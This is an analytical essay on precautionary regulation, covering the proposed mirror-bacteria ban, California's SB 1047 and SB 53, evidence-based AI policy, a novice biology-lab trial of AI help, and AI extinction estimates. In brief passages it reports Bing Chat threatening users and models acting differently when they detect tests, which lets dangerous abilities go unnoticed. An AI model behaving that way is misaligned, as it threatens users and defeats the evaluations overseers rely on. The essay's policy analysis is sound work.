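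Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and some are in clinical trials as drugs. They last longer in the body because its enzymes do not fit them, just as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. This incompatibility once made mirror organisms seem safe. As *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts, the science writer Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system with no effect on the rest of life.

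Church later joined 37 other scientists in warning that the same incompatibility could make a mirror bacterium extremely dangerous. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), appeared in *Science* in December 2024. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small injuries and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to recognise mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked and kill the host, even without a special ability to cause disease. In soil and water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

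Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one. Most of them had been sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to build such an organism. Their change of mind is some evidence that the argument is good, since it led some of them to give up a research goal.

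### How much of the argument rests on experiment

Experiments support parts of the argument that mirror bacteria could be dangerous. To produce many kinds of antibody, the immune system must cut foreign proteins into pieces and display the pieces to other cells. Mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. All claims about how a whole mirror bacterium would behave are inferences, including how fast it would grow in a body, whether it would kill, and how far it would spread.

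Some immune defences would probably still work. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* gives the example of the anthrax bacterium, whose outer capsule contains a mirror-form amino acid. A vaccine based on that material produced antibodies and helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. In workshop slides, the biomedical engineer Neha Kamat also listed defences that do not depend on handedness, such as the reactive oxygen that immune cells use to damage microbes (Kamat, 2025, *Mirror Image Biology*). Kamat expected these defences to remain effective but perhaps to act more slowly.

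These findings weaken the claim that the body would be defenceless but leave open whether it would respond in time. *Microbial Primer* points out that the immune system normally switches on its defences after receptors recognise a microbe, and nearly all the molecular patterns they recognise are handed. Defences that work against mirror bacteria would be of little use if nothing triggered them. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggests that existing antibiotics would bind less well, but this result comes from computer models.

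The most direct criticism concerns survival outside the body. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Much of the food that natural bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues accept this handicap but think that freedom from predators might outweigh it, though neither side has measured which effect is larger. Adamala and colleagues add that even a mirror bacterium confined to a few habitats could do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

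### Statements and disagreements in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, fifty years after Asilomar, participants at a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Several American funders said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. UKRI, Britain's main public funding body, took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In a brief published by United Nations University, the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

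*Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the summary of a workshop the US National Academies held in September 2025, records a wide range of opinion on how the immune system would respond. One participant thought that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. The summary presents the opinions of individual speakers, not a consensus, so it does not endorse the ban.

Days later, Gillum and colleagues polled about 125 people at another workshop in Washington, many of them biosafety officers. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% said they did not know, 34% thought it very or extremely risky, and nobody thought it risk-free. Only 27% wanted to ban research aimed at creating mirror organisms at that stage, while 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. The organisers nevertheless listed opposition to creating such organisms among the points of consensus. Their poll better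 supports the more modest conclusion that governments should already be considering regulation, which 80% of respondents endorsed.

The agreement among institutions is also less independent than it looks. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit advised by eleven of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop and helped pay for the one in Washington. That is a sensible way to get a neglected danger discussed, but the number of meetings does not independently confirm the risk.

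By February 2026, major scientific bodies had still not declared a formal moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed. He thought it was a simple request that scientists not do research aimed specifically at creating mirror life.

### Where to stop earlier research

The harder dispute is over research that might make a mirror organism easier to create later. Adamala and colleagues wanted to prevent the production of certain key components, but recommended no new limits on most work with mirror molecules. Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, thought this too vague. Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs had signed the 2024 warning and still opposed making mirror bacteria. But they feared that some people would read the ban as permitting everything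 short of the final step, and that others would read it as forbidding anything that could ever contribute to that step, which taken literally could include all of biochemistry.

One proposal would set a series of clear barriers at which research would stop until scientists and the public had reassessed it. A good barrier is easy to recognise and has an obvious moral point. The model is the line between changing genes in an existing patient and making changes that the patient's children would inherit, which has lasted about fifty years. A rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" diseases is much weaker, because people can keep broadening what counts as serious.

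One candidate for prohibition is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Some scientists want to forbid it, while others value it as a way to manufacture drugs. Even Ellington, who compared the original warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later, suggested at the National Academies workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line.

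Ellington's comparison with the transistor works better against broad limits on early research than against a ban on mirror bacteria, because the transistor had enormous benefits that nothing else could supply. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, raises a similar concern in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025). He accepts limits on dangerous creations but warns against restricting research in advance when so much is unknown. At an event described in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (GESDA, 2026), Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA also called for narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules.

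### Why agreement was easier than usual

A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little. The bacteria might produce mirror drugs in bulk, but the WHO expects that improved chemical methods could meet the need without them. Scientists would mainly lose the chance to satisfy their curiosity. Recombinant DNA was different, since biologists in 1974 already expected to learn a great deal from it, and no other method could do the same work. A permanent ban would have greatly set back biology, so it made sense to ask for a pause and then for graded rules.

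Few people had a stake in mirror organisms either. The US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for work on mirror cells in 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). There were no products, customers or large workforces to protect, as there were in the disputes over petrol and benzene and the later calls to pause AI.

There was also time to discuss the risks before anyone could create mirror life. Adamala and colleagues thought that this ability was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, gave a range of 10 to 30 years and knew of no group still trying. Both estimates are based on current trends, and faster progress would shorten them. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, describe the emerging scientific consensus as a rare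 chance to prevent a global threat from arising, which is much easier than controlling an organism or a weapon that several countries already possess.

None of this guarantees that everyone will comply. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who also signed the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed (AAI, 2025). A single group that refused could undo everyone else's work. Some scientists still see large benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where speakers discussed possible new drugs and materials and estimated their economic value.

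### What could lift the ban

The 1974 moratorium could end in two ways, with better knowledge of the hazards or with reliable containment. For mirror bacteria, Adamala and colleagues accept only better knowledge. They argue that accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories, that features meant to keep the bacteria from growing elsewhere could fail, and that someone else could repeat the work without the safeguards. They therefore also want to prevent the equivalent of the polyoma experiment, which would be to infect animals with mirror bacteria in a sealed laboratory.

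Safer research can test parts of the argument. Fady wants immunologists to check how the immune system reacts to mirror components that cannot reproduce, and thinks a well-funded laboratory should not find this hard. Ecologists could study which predators depend on the handedness of their prey's molecules. But an immune reaction to a few molecules would not prove that the body could defeat a living, evolving bacterium.

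A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose experts initially give a 20% chance that creating mirror bacteria would lead to catastrophe. They run a safe test that always gives a reassuring result if the danger is unreal, but also gives one 1% of the time if it is real. After a reassuring result, the probability of catastrophe is

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

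A second test of the same quality would lower the probability to about 1 in 40,000, and a third to about 1 in 4 million, if the tests' errors were independent. That is doubtful, because every safe test leaves out the living organism. If there is a 1% chance that this omission would make all the tests wrong, no number of reassuring results can bring the probability much below 1 in 400. Kent made the same objection to the supposedly independent arguments for the safety of Brookhaven's collider.

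How low the probability needs to be depends on what people give up. Suppose that doing without mirror bacteria would cost $10 billion, and that the feared catastrophe would kill 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. Valuing each life at $1 million makes the loss $80 trillion. By the rule for expected losses, the ban is worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe is above

$10 billion / $80 trillion = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

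If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the threshold falls to 1 in 800,000. A probability that stayed at 1 in 400 would justify keeping the ban in either case. These invented figures illustrate why a ban on the organism is easier to defend than one on early research. A ban on early research would do more harm because it would stop useful drug research. Each early experiment also adds much less to the danger than making the organism would.

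The ban could therefore become permanent in practice, even though its supporters describe it as conditional. Following Munthe's advice to fix the stopping points of an investigation in advance would help. Scientists could agree now which immune and ecological results would count as reassuring and which would justify extending the ban to more components. Gillum and colleagues describe a similar proposal for "evidence gates", scientific milestones that would automatically trigger a review.

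The best reassurance might come from nature, as it did for colliders. If biologists found mirror microbes that had lived alongside ordinary life for millions of years, the case for catastrophe would be much weaker, though a laboratory strain might still behave differently. The current consensus is that there are none on Earth, but nobody knows for certain. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes detecting mirror life from the light its molecules give off. Biologists could use such a method to search for natural mirror microbes and to watch for artificial ones. Failing to find natural ones would be little evidence about the danger, because mirror life may simply never have arisen.

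## California's SB 1047 and evidence-based AI policy

When California tried to regulate the developers of large AI models in 2024, these companies already had hundreds of millions of users and heavy investment, whereas nobody was selling mirror bacteria when biologists proposed a ban. The California bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent disasters that no AI system had yet caused, and its opponents argued that there was too little evidence for such a law.

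### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modifications of such models. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered equally severe harm by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

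Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for danger. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests. The bill forbade release if the risk of such harm was "unreasonable". Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which comes to at least $10 million for any model above the main threshold.

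SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) calls the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of modern AI, Lessig is a law professor, and Russell is a computer scientist.

### The objections and the veto

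Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. She also argued that nobody yet had standard tests for critical harm, so the bill based legal liability on guidance that did not exist. She feared that companies would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they were liable for what others did with them.

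The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it was weak evidence about the size of the danger. ChatGPT was less than two years old, and by the calculation behind the rule of three, two years without a disaster exclude only a yearly risk above 78%. Lofgren's point about testing was stronger, because a developer can't easily show that it took reasonable care if nobody knows how to measure the risk. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the campaign group Encode Justice, rejected the idea that society should wait for perfect information. But Lofgren had asked only for a "sound evidentiary basis", which is a much lower standard.

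Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, while burdening large ones even when people used them for harmless tasks.

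Governor Newsom wanted better evidence about which systems to regulate, not proof of harm. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he had asked the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to help provide that evidence. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener complained that the governor had called the risks urgent while urging caution, and denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

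### A high standard of evidence for costly measures

Li was also one of 17 researchers who, five days before the veto, made the case for evidence-based AI policy in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence of risk, because a law might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. For example, if a terrorist can already find the same instructions online, restricting a model that repeats them achieves little.

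SB 1047 already contained a version of the marginal risk test, since its definition of critical harm excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The test also fits the earlier rule for expected losses, which counts only how much a measure lowers the probability of harm.

But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the risk of an attack by 10% over the previous one. Each increase looks small, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Comparing every model with search engines, as Bommasani and his colleagues suggest, avoids this problem. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments by more than 100 experts, that some developers judge a new model partly by how much risk it adds to that of existing models.

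The demand for a high standard of evidence also leaves out the size of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with SB 1047 would cost $20 million per model. If the bill's only benefit were preventing $500 million cyberattacks, it would have to lower the chance of one by 4 percentage points per model to justify that cost. If the danger were a pandemic costing $10 trillion, lowering the chance by two in a million would be enough. The cost of compliance could be far higher than $20 million if Lofgren was right about open models.

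In the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to pursue more transparency, a possible registry of capable models, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible future conditions, such as a model acquiring a particular ability, to policy responses. By 2025 many of the same researchers were urging governments to protect outsiders who test models in good faith and to require companies to disclose their safety practices.

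### Biased evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that a policy based only on the available evidence will neglect some dangers, because that evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them, but Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily count a language model's openly offensive statements, but subtle bias is harder to detect, and the model's effects on society are harder still to predict.

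New dangers are the hardest to detect in past data. Casper and his co-authors give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above 28% per flight, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

They also compare the demand for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They print a sentence from Lofgren and her colleagues beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 article opposing action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but this proves little, because someone resisting a false alarm would use the same words. The evidence also differed. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas nobody had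 comparable data on AI and mass casualties. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges another difference, that some leaders of AI companies publicly warn about the dangers of their own products, though perhaps partly to gain influence over regulators.

Casper and his co-authors also found that five of the 17 researchers behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added in October 2024 said that several of the researchers had other affiliations, but did not list them. The article should have disclosed these ties. They are a reason to check its argument carefully, as with the physicists who judged their own colliders, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

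### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a food law might ban an ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers carry out their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because doing so produces the missing evidence.

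"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for regulation meant to produce evidence about AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, have independent experts assess the risks, document how they would shut a model down, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and would protect whistleblowers. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, and the United States only one.

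Their best argument is that a company required to assess its risks and report the results can no longer protect itself by not looking for them. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court.

Process regulation also reduces the harm done by misjudging a model's danger. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by computing power and cost, and Casper and his co-authors agree that these are poor measures of danger. But if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a registration rule only requires its developer to do some paperwork, whereas a ban could keep a useful product off the market. Casper and his co-authors add that leading developers had already promised to do much of what the 15 goals would require.

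Both groups of researchers want more disclosure, testing before release and reporting of harm afterwards, and even Lofgren supported SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers. The two groups disagree mainly about how strongly to insist on evidence before adopting more costly measures. SB 1047 was hard to classify because it combined process rules, which required protocols, audits and incident reports, with a substantive ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

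### The evidence dilemma and SB 53

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. In the 2026 edition, which Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper helped write, Bengio and colleagues kept the term. They described the evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, as robust, but found that the evidence for dangers from future systems came from models, laboratory studies and theory.

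The earlier example of whether to build clean power plants now or in ten years assumed that everyone would learn the truth just by waiting. That is less likely with AI, because companies hold much of the relevant information. A government that waits without requiring companies to share it may know little more in ten years than it does today.

In June 2025, Li and her fellow experts published their report for Newsom, which recommended transparency, checks by outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. They also held that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, in response to the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

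| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
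| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeated violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Newsom thus accepted the computing threshold he had criticised in 2024, now that it mostly triggered disclosure requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would only have required them to say whether they could.

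The federal government has been less receptive. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Researchers, however, now commonly accept the case for producing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, asks policymakers to set up systems for leading developers to report information that helps scientists study the risks.

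### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Lofgren had asked for evidence about weapons, and researchers have since run a large experiment on part of that question. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

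For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main test required them to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices normally succeed, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%.

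The trial had little statistical power because so few people succeeded. Hong and her colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who had thought it equally likely that AI made no difference or that it doubled the success rate should have become only somewhat more sceptical. The result is about 2.5 times as likely if AI makes no difference, which lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 29%.

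Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. With AI, 69% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

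The estimated benefit, which Hong and her colleagues call modest, could still matter. Suppose there were a 1% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic that would kill a million people, and AI multiplied that chance by 1.4. The expected toll would rise by 4,000 deaths a year. This is only an illustration, because success in a laboratory exercise is a poor guide to the chance of an attack. The trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, for example. Its results are still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists.

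The results were soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running, and all three companies had released newer models by the time Hong and her colleagues published their paper in February 2026. Hong and her colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced systems could do. Bengio (2025), in an update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, had already explained that a yearly report could not keep up with changes that sometimes take only weeks.

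Benzene, by comparison, affects the body the same way today as it did in 1977, so studies of it could accumulate for decades. With AI, reassuring results go out of date sooner than alarming ones. If a model can teach a novice to make a virus, later models probably can too, unless their developers prevent it. Later models may also be able to do this even if earlier ones could not.

### If-then commitments

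One response to rapid change is to agree in advance on what to do once there is evidence. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises certain safeguards if its models reach a specified level of ability. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could greatly help novices make biological weapons until the developer has added stronger filters and better protection against theft. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025.

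If-then commitments combine the two standards. Measurements determine when the safeguards apply, but the safeguards are supposed to come before anyone is harmed. People who disagree about the future can therefore agree on a commitment. Someone who doubts that models will ever be able to help make weapons expects the commitment to impose little burden, since its condition would never be met. The blueprint that Bommasani and his colleagues proposed works the same way, as do the "evidence gates" suggested for research on mirror life.

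A company could promise safeguards if tests show that a model is dangerous, or unless tests show that it is not, and the choice of wording determines where the burden of proof falls. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic did so in May for Claude Opus 4, one of the models that Hong's participants used that summer. The trial's result does not make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the company had to decide before the trial began, and even afterwards nobody could rule out that the models substantially helped novices.

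The main concern is that tests may not give a warning in time. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when they do, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Quick tests also differ from real work. Models had outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory biology, yet Hong's participants gained little from using them in the laboratory. Realistic trials are more informative but slow.

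AI can improve substantially during the delay. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the programming tasks AI could reliably complete grew from ones that would take a person under 10 minutes to ones that would take about half an hour. If a dangerous ability also tripled in a year, it would double in the nearly eight months between the start of Hong's trial and the publication of its results. A developer that relied on such trials would therefore need safeguards ready when a model was no more than halfway to the dangerous level.

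It is also unclear who should set that level. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a model's release, a developer's judgement that the risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company under commercial pressure could set its thresholds too high to be useful and still comply.

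## Estimates of extinction risk from AI and the 2026 proposals for a ban

The California bills dealt with disasters far short of extinction, but in September 2026 public argument turned to whether AI would kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

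Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him in a public post. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Prominent AI researchers had been giving similar warnings for years, but according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or a marketing stunt, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

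### What the percentages measure

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, not a frequency, and other people's figures vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the danger is much smaller than that of nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

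The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods. Amodei estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which need not kill everyone. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) misreports Hubinger's estimate as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk in the first four would be only about 4%.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

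In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest argument against basing policy on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they hold that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable model, or judgement.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

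Researchers can sometimes use a model to estimate a risk that has no past cases. No asteroid is known to have wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. Researchers can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave, and there is no comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

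The remaining basis for estimates is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events, spent several months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

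A forecaster's record on other questions can sometimes be a reason to trust them, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot show whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

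These numbers are so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. The rule of three gives a simpler check. If someone assigns 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that person has probably been exaggerating, so such exaggeration is detectable in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that skill at predicting ordinary rare events carries over to human extinction.

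They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers that reasonable people can reject, and that anyone who wants restrictions must justify the estimates used to support them. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader commented under the essay, uncertainty applies in both directions. No past cases or tested model support the claim about restrictions either.

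Anyone who rejects a measure because it costs too much is assuming that the danger is below some level, even if they decline to name a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that officials also use methods that describe uncertainty without probabilities.

### Resilience as an alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. New methods take time to become usable products, and people and firms then take time to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, and much human work to consist of controlling it.

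From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prioritize gathering evidence to reduce uncertainty and making society resilient enough to absorb attacks and accidents from any source. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

In September 2026 they published another essay, which The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) summarises. They argue that alignment alone cannot keep AI safe. Developers also need to monitor and confine their systems, organisations should use AI to defend themselves against AI attacks, and essential services need plans for recovering from successful attacks.

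These measures are sensible on almost any view of the danger. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against criminals, hostile states and rogue AI. But resilience helps only if people survive to recover, so it protects much better against damaging attacks than against extinction. *AI as Normal Technology* also presents its scenario as the median outcome and does not try to attach probabilities to it. Someone could agree that this scenario is the most likely and still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

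### Other objections to the warnings

Shendruk, a data journalist, makes the same point about evidence as Narayanan and Kapoor, and calls the estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". She adds that they distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos, and cites a database of more than 1,600 reported incidents. These incidents are a good reason to deal with present harms, but counting them cannot show how dangerous later systems will be. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the systems people fear.

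The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that machines will probably become superintelligent eventually. But he argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting to kill people to killing everyone. He thinks those who predict extinction underrate human resourcefulness and know little about war.

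In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026), who models complex social systems, asks for more precision about the danger and uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In many scenarios the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear war, and AI only makes it more likely or makes it happen sooner. Virologists and experts on nuclear war therefore hold much of the relevant evidence, and public health and disarmament might reduce the risk more than rules on AI.

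Benthall is right that claims about viruses need evidence from virology. But bringing a danger forward matters if it leaves less time to prepare a defence, and restricting AI may be one of the less burdensome ways to gain that time. He also recognises that his argument applies less well to Hinton's main fear, that AI would dominate humanity for its own ends. He would investigate this fear by studying how people have dominated each other in the past, and how easily humans could cut off an AI's energy and spare parts.

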